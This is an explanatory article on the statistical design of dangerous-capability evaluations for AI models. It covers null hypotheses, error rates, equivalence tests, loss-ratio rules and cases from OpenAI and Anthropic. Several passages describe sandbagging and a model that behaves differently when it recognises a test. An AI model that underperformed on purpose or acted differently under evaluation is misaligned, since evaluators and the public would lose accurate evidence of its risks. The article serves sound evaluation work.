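# Statistical design of dangerous-capability evaluations when a model's risk can change after testing

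## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation measure, and what is decided on it?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers most often test for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for attacks on computer networks. Several also test whether a model could automate AI research. The company's own staff, outside specialists or government institutes may run the tests, usually before the company releases the model.

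Most large developers have promised to take stronger precautions if evaluations show that a model has reached certain levels of capability, called thresholds. METR, a research nonprofit, found in the August 2024 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that every policy it studied set such thresholds. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, counted twelve developers with such policies by April 2026. The evaluator has to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, and the evidence is always a sample of questions, attempts and people.

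### Question sets, agent tasks, red teams and human trials

Question sets are quick to run and easy to repeat. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about practical laboratory know-how, written by PhD-level virologists. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 22% for human experts and 40.7% for the model gpt-oss-120b. The margin is wide, but a model that can answer a question about a failed experiment may not be able to rescue one.

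Agent tasks come closer to real work. The model receives tools and must complete a job with many steps, as in Cybench, a collection of network-security tasks. Evaluators must first build a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a working procedure, and their design choices affect the score. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, left the details of agent tests out of its guide to automated testing and to other documents, because scaffold design and agent reliability raise separate problems.

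In expert red-teaming, specialists take the attacker's role and probe the model for weak points and for help that would matter to a real adversary. Their findings are often judgements. For example, Zhang summarises Anthropic's exercises with Claude Opus 4.6 as suggesting that the model could multiply research effort but could not produce truly novel ideas. Other experts with other resources might have judged differently. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that these exercises stop once harmful text appears, and rarely establish what a motivated person could have managed with a search engine.

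Human trials supply that comparison by measuring uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with internet search alone. Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it. They also ask for a further group of trials in which the AI works alone, to show whether the person contributes anything. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign of a newly created ability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, that result may also be due to chance, since ten people who each have a 10% chance of success will all fail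 about 35% of the time.

### Release, restrict, add safeguards or test further

Zhang describes company policies as nested if-then commitments. If a model stays below every threshold, the company can release it under ordinary precautions. If it crosses a lower threshold, the company may restrict access to verified users. If it crosses a higher one, the company may decide against a public release, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities. At the top tier of OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company is to halt development until its safeguards and security meet a stricter standard.

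Similarly, signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable (*AI Act Documents*). Otherwise they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again. A company that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, permanently gives up some of these options because it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

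The tests are often inconclusive. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers in 2025 could not rule out that further testing would show a model to be over a threshold, so they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It warned that clearly ruling out its next threshold might soon become difficult or impossible. A policy therefore needs a rule for inconclusive results as well as for clear ones.

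### What a model can do, tends to do and is free to do

A model that fails a test may lack the ability to do the task. It may also have the ability but fail because it tends not to use it or because safeguards block it.

The distinction between ability and tendency (called "propensity" in the literature) goes back to a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes it up and remarks that a demonstrated ability reveals little about when a system will use it. Poor performance also doesn't prove that a system lacks an ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of an AI system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which makes it less likely to succeed at persuasion. An evaluator who attributed its failure to weak skills would be wrong, and further training might remove the reluctance while leaving the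 skill in place.

Safeguards also make evaluation results harder to interpret. Suppose a version of a model without refusal training completes 60 of 100 harmful tasks, while the version on sale refuses nearly everything and completes 2. Both figures are correct, but the 60 is evidence about capability, while the 2 reflects capability and safeguards together and holds only as long as nobody gets round the safeguards. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) therefore calls for evaluation teams to have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. It also calls for developers to test the safeguards under attack, and to do so more thoroughly when the release decision relies more heavily on them.

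Tendencies are probably the hardest of the three to measure, because a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recounts that Claude 4.6 referred to being under evaluation so often in its output that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, declined to treat its own results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Capability tests have a related problem called "sandbagging", in which a model underperforms and so looks less capable than it is.

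For these reasons, many researchers treat a capability result as a lower bound. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) formalize this simply in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangers on a single scale of severity, give the tests a sensitivity at each point on the scale, and use the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. The chance of detecting that a model has crossed a threshold is then 1 − exp(−A), where A is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the model's true level. Just past the threshold, A is close to zero, and so is the chance of detection. That chance is under 10% at A = 0.1 and reaches 95% only when A is about 3. This approach assumes that tests never overstate danger. Real tests can overstate it, for instance when the answers have leaked into the training data, so a full account has to allow for errors in both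 directions.

### The two errors in thirty trials

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a 10% success rate on some harmful task. In practice, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, company frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds found in aviation or nuclear power. The success rate, p, is the probability that the tested system succeeds in one trial, which is a single independent attempt. The evaluators can't observe p directly, so they run 30 trials and count the successes.

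They start from a null hypothesis, a claim they presume true unless the data would be sufficiently unlikely if it were. Suppose their null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, meaning that p is 10% or more. The alternative hypothesis is that p is lower. They will reject the null and clear the model only if the model fails all 30 trials. A model with a success rate of exactly 10% fails all 30 with probability 0.9³⁰, about 4.2%, and a more capable model does so less often. The risk of a false clearance, which means concluding that a model is below a threshold when it is at or above it, is therefore at most about 4.2%.

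The opposite mistake, a false alarm, is to conclude that a model is at or above the threshold when it is below. A model with a success rate of 1% fails all 30 trials with probability 0.99³⁰, or 74%. In the remaining 26% of cases it succeeds at least once, and the evaluators go on treating it as dangerous. The 74% is the power of the test, the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. Power depends on which alternative is stated. A model with a success rate of 5% is also below the threshold, but this test would clear it only 21% of the time.

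Evaluators can also report an upper confidence bound, the highest success rate compatible with the data at a stated confidence level. For no successes in 30 trials, the 95% bound is the success rate p at which (1 − p)³⁰ equals 0.05, which is 9.5%. If the true rate were any higher, 30 straight failures would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound is under 10%, so the model passes, but a single success would have raised it to about 15%.

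Now suppose the evaluators' null hypothesis is that the model is safe, meaning p is 1% or less. They want to flag a safe model as dangerous no more than 5% of the time, so they flag a model only if they see two or more successes.

| | Presume danger (null: p is 10% or more) | Presume safety (null: p is 1% or less) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for 30 trials | Clear the model only at 0 successes | Raise the alarm only at 2 or more |
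| False clearance, if p is 10% | 4.2% (type I error) | 18% (type II error) |
| False alarm, if p is 1% | 26% (type II error) | 3.6% (type I error) |
| Verdict on 1 success | Not cleared | No alarm |

The same result, one success in 30 trials, leads to opposite decisions depending on which presumption evaluators adopt. Which one they should adopt is a separate dispute.

Which mistake counts as a type I error depends on the choice of null hypothesis. A type I error is the rejection of a true null, and a type II error is the failure to reject a false one, so a missed danger is a type I error in the left-hand column of the table and a type II error in the right-hand one. Published work does not always use the same null. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes acceptable risk the null. Vaccaro and colleagues call a missed danger a "false negative", which fits that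 choice but would mislead under the other. If an evaluator reports only that it held type I errors to 5%, readers can't tell whether it was limiting missed dangers or false alarms. The terms "false clearance" and "false alarm" mean the same thing under either null.

### The tested system is a model plus conditions

The example simplified by treating p as a property of the model alone. As Kaur points out, an observed rate depends jointly on the model, the elicitation method, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even when the model stays the same. Elicitation is the effort made to get a model to show its full ability, and it includes prompting, tools, scaffolding and training. The rate also depends on the choice of tasks and the computing budget.

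The format of a question can change a model's score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same benchmarks. The multiple-choice format lowered measured safety but raised measured capability: resistance to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was 20 percentage points lower, and scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 9 points higher. These benchmarks don't test for dangerous capabilities, but gaps this large are enough to move a model's score across a threshold.

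The result also depends on how many attempts the evaluation allows. Zhang asks whether success within 5 attempts or within 100 better reflects an attacker's resources. If a model succeeds in 1% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 4.9% in 5 attempts and 63% in 100. The model is therefore below a 10% threshold with 5 attempts and far above it with 100, and choosing between them requires a judgment about attackers that testing the model cannot settle.

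Policies are meant to settle such choices by referring to the people and uses of concern. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires evaluators to at least match the elicitation skill of the relevant misusers and the tools and scaffolds of expected use. For risk assessment, it also defines "the model" as all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards and those in wide use. This approach seems right, but it requires a clear description of the misuser, and Zhang found that few policies give one. Magic, a coding-AI company, describes a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, while others write only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced".

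Every one of these conditions can change after the test, through changes to the model's weights, to the software and computing budget around it, or to the conditions in which people use it. The old estimate of p remains sound for the system that the evaluators tested, but the system in use may have a different p. The EU code's reporting rules allow for such changes. A developer that goes ahead must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and set out the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that explanation would no longer hold (*AI Act Documents*).

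## Should evaluators presume that a model is safe or that it is dangerous?

If p is the model's success rate and p₀ is the threshold, evaluators who presume safety take p < p₀ as their null hypothesis, and those who presume danger take p ≥ p₀.

Researchers use both presumptions. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi make danger the null hypothesis, so evaluators have to establish that a capability is absent. They applied their tests to published evaluation data and found that the evaluations behind several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too little statistical power at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

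For fine-tuned models, *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) uses the null hypothesis that the changes to the model are legitimate, so the evaluator has to prove that they compromised its safety. A model that was cleared before the changes therefore stays cleared until someone collects evidence against it.

### Who has to produce the evidence

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption. They write a requirement as a function g of the AI system, and the system complies if g is zero or less. For a capability threshold, g would be p − p₀. An auditor who presumes compliance reports that the system complies unless strong evidence shows otherwise, so the burden of proof falls on the auditor or the regulator. The company then has no incentive to hand over data, because without data nobody can reject the presumption.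 If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the burden falls on the company, which then has a reason to supply evidence of compliance.

Their example is New York City's Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's rules require enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant", but they don't name a null hypothesis. If auditors presume that a tool is fair, employers do best by releasing as little data as they can. A significance test also can't confirm a null hypothesis, only reject it, so under that presumption the audit of a fair tool would be significant only by chance, however much data the employer supplied.

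AI developers face the same incentives, and they often control the model, the budget and the number of trials. If evaluators presume that a model is safe, a short test with weak elicitation is least likely to find evidence of danger. If they presume that it is dangerous, a short test is not enough to clear it, so the developer has to keep testing or add safeguards. Cen and Alur presume compliance in their analysis but suggest shifting the burden of proof when it would be too heavy for the auditor. That seems to be the case for the most capable models, since outside evaluators can test the version without safeguards only if the developer gives them access.

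### Thirty failures, then fifty-nine

If the threshold is a 5% success rate and a model fails all 30 of its trials, the test is inconclusive under either presumption. A model exactly at the threshold would fail all 30 about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰), so evaluators who presume danger cannot reject that presumption at the usual 5% significance level. The 95% upper confidence bound on the model's success rate is 9.5%, which is also well above the threshold. Evaluators who presume safety cannot reject their presumption either, because zero successes is the result that fits it best.

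If a model fails all 59 trials, the evaluators can reject "dangerous", because a model with a 5% success rate would fail them all only about 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). With 58 trials, that probability would be 5.1%, slightly too high to reject. The table shows how many successes lead to each verdict when the threshold for danger is a 5% success rate and each test is run at the 5% significance level.

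| Verdict | 30 trials | 59 trials |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" rejected, model cleared | No result is enough | 0 successes |
| Neither presumption rejected | 0 to 4 | 1 to 6 |
| "Safe" rejected, alarm raised | 5 or more | 7 or more |

The choice of presumption changes the decision only in the middle row. With 30 trials, a model with a true success rate of 10%, twice the threshold, falls in that row 82% of the time, and evaluators who presume safety would approve it.

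OpenAI ran a test of this size on ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse and use software. According to the July 2025 system card, the agent made 30 unaided attempts to break into a simulated network modelled on a small online retailer, and all of them failed. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is again 9.5% per attempt. But OpenAI's main measure was whether a model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts, and at 9.5% per attempt the chance of that is 70%. The 30 failures alone therefore could not rule out that the agent would usually break in if given 12 attempts.

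OpenAI did have better evidence than the zero success rate. It also tracked intermediate milestones, and no model got very far into the attack without help. Milestones matter because 30 attempts that nearly succeed and 30 that fail early are both scored as 0 out of 30, though only the early failures are reassuring. OpenAI judged the agent to be below its High threshold for cybersecurity.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a finding of safety

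Kaur compares AI safety testing to early drug approval, when a lack of observed harm in small trials was treated as evidence of safety. The failures that followed, including thalidomide, led to the modern requirement for preregistered trials with adequate power. Mayo (2004), in *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, gives the general principle that a test is good evidence that an error is absent if it did not detect the error but very probably would have if it were present. A 30-trial test that has an 82% chance of missing a model at twice the threshold falls far short of this standard.

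Evaluators often make the same mistake when they compare two things, such as people with and without a model, or an updated model and its predecessor. The usual null hypothesis is that there is no difference. As *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains, a non-significant result is consistent both with equivalence and with a test that lacked the power to detect a difference.

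Suppose an old version of a model succeeds in 20 of 100 trials and a new version succeeds in 26. The difference is not statistically significant (p-value about 0.31), but the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 16. An evaluator who reported only "no significant increase in capability" would be correct but would leave out the possibility of a large increase.

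Very large samples cause the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, used more than 11,000 paired trials, so even a negligible effect would be statistically significant.

Equivalence tests deal with both problems. The evaluator first fixes a margin, δ, the largest difference that would not matter. The most common procedure, called TOST (two one-sided tests), then sets up two nulls:

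- The true difference is δ or more.
- The true difference is −δ or less.

The evaluator tests each null separately, usually at the 5% level, and claims equivalence only after rejecting both. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends the 95% interval, which is slightly stricter. With a margin of 5 points, the comparison above fails because its interval reaches 16 points. If the evaluator ran 2,000 trials of each version and saw success rates of 20% and 21%, the interval would run from about −1 to 3 points, and the new version would pass.

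The null hypotheses in an equivalence test are that the difference is large, so the evaluator starts by presuming a problem and must disprove it. Running too few trials therefore makes a claim of safety harder to support. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for this reason whenever a study of uplift finds no significant effect.

A non-inferiority test checks for a change in only one direction. *Suitability Filter* (2025) uses one whose null hypothesis is that a classifier does worse on users' data than on its test data by more than a preset margin. For a dangerous capability, the worrying change is an increase, so the evaluator would presume that the new version succeeds more often than the old by at least δ. Testing one direction is usually enough, because a loss of capability doesn't make a model more dangerous. But a large unexplained drop in the success rate would be a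 reason to look for sandbagging or a broken scaffold.

### Choosing the margin

If the tolerated error rate is set high enough, almost any model will pass. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested whether its evaluation procedure would wrongly accept a signal on 20 components that contained none. It found no errors, but based its safety verdict on the upper bound for the error rate rather than on the count of zero. That bound was 13.9%, which passed because the tolerance had been fixed in advance at 20%. With a tolerance of 10%, the same 20 results would have failed.

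Evaluators should choose the margin before they see the results and base it on the harm in question. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest starting from the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold uplift as an example. With a fivefold margin, the roughly fourfold gain in accuracy that novices showed in the Scale AI trial would not count as a safety concern. A ratio also doesn't show the absolute size of a change, since a fivefold uplift could raise the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%.

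Margins in percentage points have the reverse weakness. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) used TOST to check whether speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by having a second model draft text for it to verify, changed the model's scores on safety tasks and two general capability tests. With a margin of 3 points either way, 25 of 27 comparisons passed. That margin may suit a safety score near 90%, but a near quadrupling of a dangerous capability's success rate, from 1% to 3.9%, would also fall within it.

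In the two comparisons that did not pass, both versions had identical scores at the top of the scale, where the approximate formula for the confidence interval breaks down. It also breaks down at the bottom of the scale, where 0 successes in 30 trials gives a standard error of zero and an upper bound of 0%. Tests that produce few or no successes therefore need exact binomial calculations, like those behind the 9.5% bound.

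*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports the tightest margin that the data support instead of choosing one. For a positive difference tested at the 5% level, this margin is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, or about 16 points in the 100-trial example and 3 points in the 2,000-trial one. Researchers then can't pick a margin to suit their results, and readers can apply their own. Before the model goes on sale, somebody still has to decide how large an increase is acceptable.

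The choice also depends on how a model might change after release. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), it is hard to rule out that better scaffolding could make even a weak model dangerous after release, so developers who argue that a model is incapable of causing serious harm need to show that its abilities are far below the dangerous level.

### Where developers already presume danger

Evaluators who say they "cannot rule out" that a model is dangerous have failed to reject the null hypothesis that it is dangerous. Developers have increasingly treated this result as a reason to act.

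Anthropic wrote a presumption of danger into its policy. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it explained that models need stronger safeguards if they reach capability thresholds "or if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below them". Anthropic had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below. Opus 4 scored clearly higher on key evaluations, and Anthropic wrote in the accompanying report that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard", its stricter set of safeguards and security measures. It applied the standard without having determined that the model required it, and said it might remove or adjust the measures if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

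OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology while stating that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that earlier models had already come close to the threshold, and that several seemingly minor increases could together carry a model across it. Comparing each model only with the one before can miss this. Five updates that each stay within a 3-point margin can add up to almost 15 points, so evaluators also need a fixed limit. In August 2025, OpenAI applied the same precaution to gpt-5-thinking.

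OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a more elaborate rule for cybersecurity. OpenAI had identified three skills that attackers needed in past attacks that did severe harm: discovering useful exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It matched each skill with a benchmark. Strong results on all three benchmarks were necessary but not sufficient for High capability. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one and stayed below High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to score high enough on all three, so OpenAI treated it as High "even though we cannot be certain that it actually has these capabilities".

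Under this rule, the presumption of danger applies only after a model has passed all three tests. Until then, one poor benchmark result can keep a model below High, so that result deserves as much scrutiny as any other evidence that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough for High. On CVE-Bench, the benchmark OpenAI used to assess consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the gap is about three attempts in 102, well within what chance could produce. OpenAI also weighed other evidence, but nobody could tell from these two scores alone which model had crossed a threshold.

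OpenAI used the same wording at its highest level in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had more evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had moved from failing to reject the hypothesis that Astra was dangerous to rejecting the hypothesis that it was safe. The precaution was right in this case, but one case is little evidence of how often such precautions will be right.

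The two kinds of statement are easy to confuse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) read the post as a statement of what OpenAI believed the model could do, but also quoted the company's admission that it had no definitive evidence. A label such as "not cleared" would be harder to misread in this way than "High".

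### Objections to presuming danger

Presuming danger will deny clearance to some harmless models. Under the 59-trial rule, a model with a success rate of 1%, a fifth of the threshold, has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once and so being denied clearance. Its users then face restrictions from safeguards that the model does not need. OpenAI expects the checks on Astra to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, and Anthropic concedes that its filters may occasionally block harmless questions.

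More trials reduce these false alarms without making false clearances more likely. Developers can also screen models with cheap tests and presume danger only for those that do well, as OpenAI does in cybersecurity, provided that the screening tests rarely miss a capable model. Whether the remaining false alarms are acceptable depends on how much worse it would be to miss a danger. *Risky Business*, published by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, favors caution and recommends that other developers follow OpenAI's treatment of ChatGPT agent.

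A harder objection is that developers may be unable to overturn the presumption at all. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Anthropic's models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but those tests aren't enough to make a strong case that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

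The thresholds are part of the difficulty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that they can be fairly abstract, and that evaluators have to rely on stand-in tasks because they can't watch an amateur try to build a bioweapon. Until someone translates a threshold into a success rate on a suitable task, no number of failed trials can show that a model is below it.

However, this ambiguity also prevents evaluators from proving that a model is dangerous, so if they presumed safety, every model in the zone would pass by default. A developer that can't show that a model is incapable can still try to show that the risks are under control, which partly solves this problem. Anthropic did this with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but found that it, too, was increasingly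 hard to rule out, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users or developers, as it had already committed to do for all frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Presuming danger works only while the required precautions are feasible. Anthropic found that it could adopt the ASL-3 safeguards on its own at reasonable cost. It doubts that this will hold at higher levels, and cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". If presuming danger triggers requirements that a company can't meet, the company comes under pressure to weaken them or stop presuming danger. Anthropic gave the zone of ambiguity as one of its reasons for restructuring its policy in February 2026, along with an anti-regulatory political climate and the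 difficulty of meeting the higher requirements alone. It also found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for getting other companies and governments to act. A company can protect its own users by labeling a model dangerous as a precaution, but the label is poor evidence for anyone who doubts the danger.

The last objection is that presuming danger encourages developers to use tests that are easy to pass. A developer needs the model to fail, and it can easily produce failures by supplying poor tools, setting tasks far harder than the real threat requires or counting refusals as failures. Fifty-nine such failures would meet the statistical requirement without being evidence that the model is safe. Cen and Alur leave this sort of manipulation as an open problem.

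Evaluators should require evidence about the test as well as about the model. By Mayo's principle, repeated failures are evidence that a model lacks a capability only if a model with that capability would probably have succeeded. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusal isn't mistaken for inability. In the simulated network attacks, it also ran trials in which models received part of the solution, and they then solved the tasks with high accuracy. These trials confirmed that the test could register a success, but they did not show that the unaided trials brought out the models' full ability. Evaluators can also choose tasks that any real attacker would have to complete but that are easier than the real attack. A model that fails those tasks despite good tools and many attempts is unlikely to manage the attack itself.

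## How do the costs of a missed danger and a false alarm set the standard of evidence?

The 5% error rate and 80% power that researchers usually aim for are conventions. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, calls such values arbitrary because they ignore the consequences of each error and how plausible the hypotheses were before the study. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only if chance alone would produce a signal that strong at most about once in 3.5 million experiments. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) calls even this criterion "without foundation" when physicists apply it to every question.

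The conventional figures also put a price on each error, though few people who use them have chosen that price. Suppose a type I error matters ω times as much as a type II error. Grieve gives a formula for the error rates, α and β, that make ωα + β as small as possible when the measurements follow a normal distribution:

α = Φ(−ln ω/θ − θ/2) and β = Φ(ln ω/θ − θ/2)

Here θ is the distance between the two hypotheses in standard errors, which grows with the amount of data, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The conventional error rates of 5% and 20% fit this formula when θ is about 2.5 and ω is about 2.7. Evaluators who presume danger and use these rates are therefore treating a false clearance as 2.7 times as serious as a false alarm. If they presume safety instead, they are treating the false alarm as 2.7 times as serious, which is hard to defend if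 the missed danger is a biological weapon.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift studies should reverse the usual priorities because a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. They ask for at least 95% power at the 5% significance level, which cuts the risk of missing the smallest worrying effect from the conventional 20% to 5%. But with both error rates at 5%, ω is only 1, so their minimum standard still treats the two errors as equally serious. If a false clearance mattered 100 times as much as a false alarm, the best use of the data behind a conventional test with 80% power at the 5% level would be to limit false clearances to 0.1%, which would deny clearance to 73% of safe models.

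### What each error costs

A false clearance can lead a company to release a dangerous model without the precautions it needs. The expected harm depends on how many people would misuse the model, how much more damage it would let them do, and how quickly the company could respond. It is therefore greater for an open-weight model, which the company can't recall, than for an equally capable model that the company can switch off.

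A false alarm causes delay, lost benefits and needless restrictions on users. Grieve describes Isakov and colleagues' model of clinical trials, in which every additional patient delays an effective drug for everyone who needs it. Extra testing of a safe AI model similarly delays its benefits for all its users. These harms are hard to measure. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI release decisions, treats the cost of delay as unobservable and different for each company and release, so it tries a range of values.

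The harm from each error also depends on the decision that follows the test. A false alarm does little harm if the developer responds by adding a filter that blocks a few harmless questions, but it may cost billions of dollars and delay useful research if the developer halts development. A developer therefore shouldn't use the same standard of evidence for every threshold in its policy.

### The loss-ratio rule

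Let L, the loss ratio, be the cost of a false clearance divided by the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, a false clearance costs L units. For a choice between releasing a model and withholding it, the rule follows in four steps:

1. Releasing the model is a mistake only if it is dangerous, so the expected cost of release is P(dangerous | data) × L.
2. Withholding it is a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected cost of withholding is P(safe | data) × 1.
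3. Release is justified if its expected cost is no higher than that of withholding. Rearranged, this means that the odds of danger after the test, P(dangerous | data) / P(safe | data), must be at most 1/L.
4. By Bayes' theorem, these odds equal the odds of danger before the test, O, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, Λ = P(data | dangerous) / P(data | safe).

So O × Λ must be at most 1/L, which means that release is justified only if **Λ ≤ 1/(L × O)**.

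Kaur states this rule in a July 2026 preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory. The algebra is correct. Grieve traces the idea to Leonard Savage, Jerome Cornfield and other statisticians of the 1960s. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives an equivalent rule for factories, which is to approve a process if its probability of failure is at most 1/(1 + L).

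Kaur's example is a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay (L = 100) and starts from even odds (O = 1). The data must then be at least 100 times as probable if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. That puts the probability of danger after the test at no more than 1/101, or just under 1%.

Thirty failures in 30 trials don't meet this standard. For the dangerous and safe models in the earlier example, with success rates of 10% and 1%, the probabilities of 30 failures were 4.2% and 74%, so Λ is 0.057. The 4.2% is low enough to clear the model under the usual 5% rule, but starting from even odds, the model still has a 5.4% chance of being dangerous. Λ falls below 0.01 only after 49 straight failures.

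The likelihood ratio also depends on the success rate assumed for a safe model. If a safe model succeeds 5% of the time instead of 1%, Λ for the same 30 failures is 0.20, which is much weaker evidence. Kaur's sample sizes are large partly because he assumes that a safe model has half the harm rate of a dangerous one. Real models can have any success rate, so a full calculation averages over the plausible rates on each side of the threshold.

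### How much depends on the prior

The table shows the highest likelihood ratio that would justify release for different loss ratios and different probabilities of danger before the test.

| Probability of danger before the test | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.011 | 0.0011 | 0.00011 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 0.99 | 0.099 |

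The 30 failures (Λ = 0.057) would justify release in six of these twelve cases. At L = 100, they are enough if the prior probability of danger is 10% but not if it is 50%. If the prior is 1%, almost any result that makes danger less likely is enough, and if it is slightly below 1%, the company could release the model without testing it.

A developer that wants to release a model therefore has as much reason to argue for a low prior as to run a weak test. Evaluators should fix the prior before the main test and base it on evidence that outsiders can check, such as how close the previous model came to the threshold and how much the new one has improved on benchmarks that are easy to run. They shouldn't count the same benchmark results again in the likelihood ratio.

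Some statisticians recommend even odds when there is no reliable information about the prior, but even odds are not neutral. If evaluators give a model a 50% chance of being dangerous in each of three independent areas, they also give it an 87.5% chance of being dangerous in at least one.

Doubts about elicitation can matter more than the prior. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model would fail every trial because it was sandbagging or had a poor scaffold. Then the probability of the data given danger is at least 10%, and Λ can't fall below 0.1, however many trials the evaluators run. With L = 100 and even odds, no number of failed trials would justify release. Before release, the evaluators would need to be at least 99% sure that their test would have exposed a dangerous model. Kaur recommends measuring how often a test brings out the capability in a reference model known to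 have it. He finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

### Testing several capabilities at once

Developers usually test for many dangerous capabilities before a release. If evaluators presume safety and raise the alarm when any one of ten independent tests is significant at the 5% level, a model exactly at the safety limit on all ten will set off an alarm about 40% of the time. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the ten would have to be significant at the 0.5% level.

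This correction makes danger harder to detect. In a 30-trial test of the null hypothesis that a model's success rate is 1% or less, evaluators would need three successes to raise the alarm instead of two. Their chance of missing a model with a 10% success rate would rise from 18% to 41%. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks and recommend reporting both corrected and uncorrected results.

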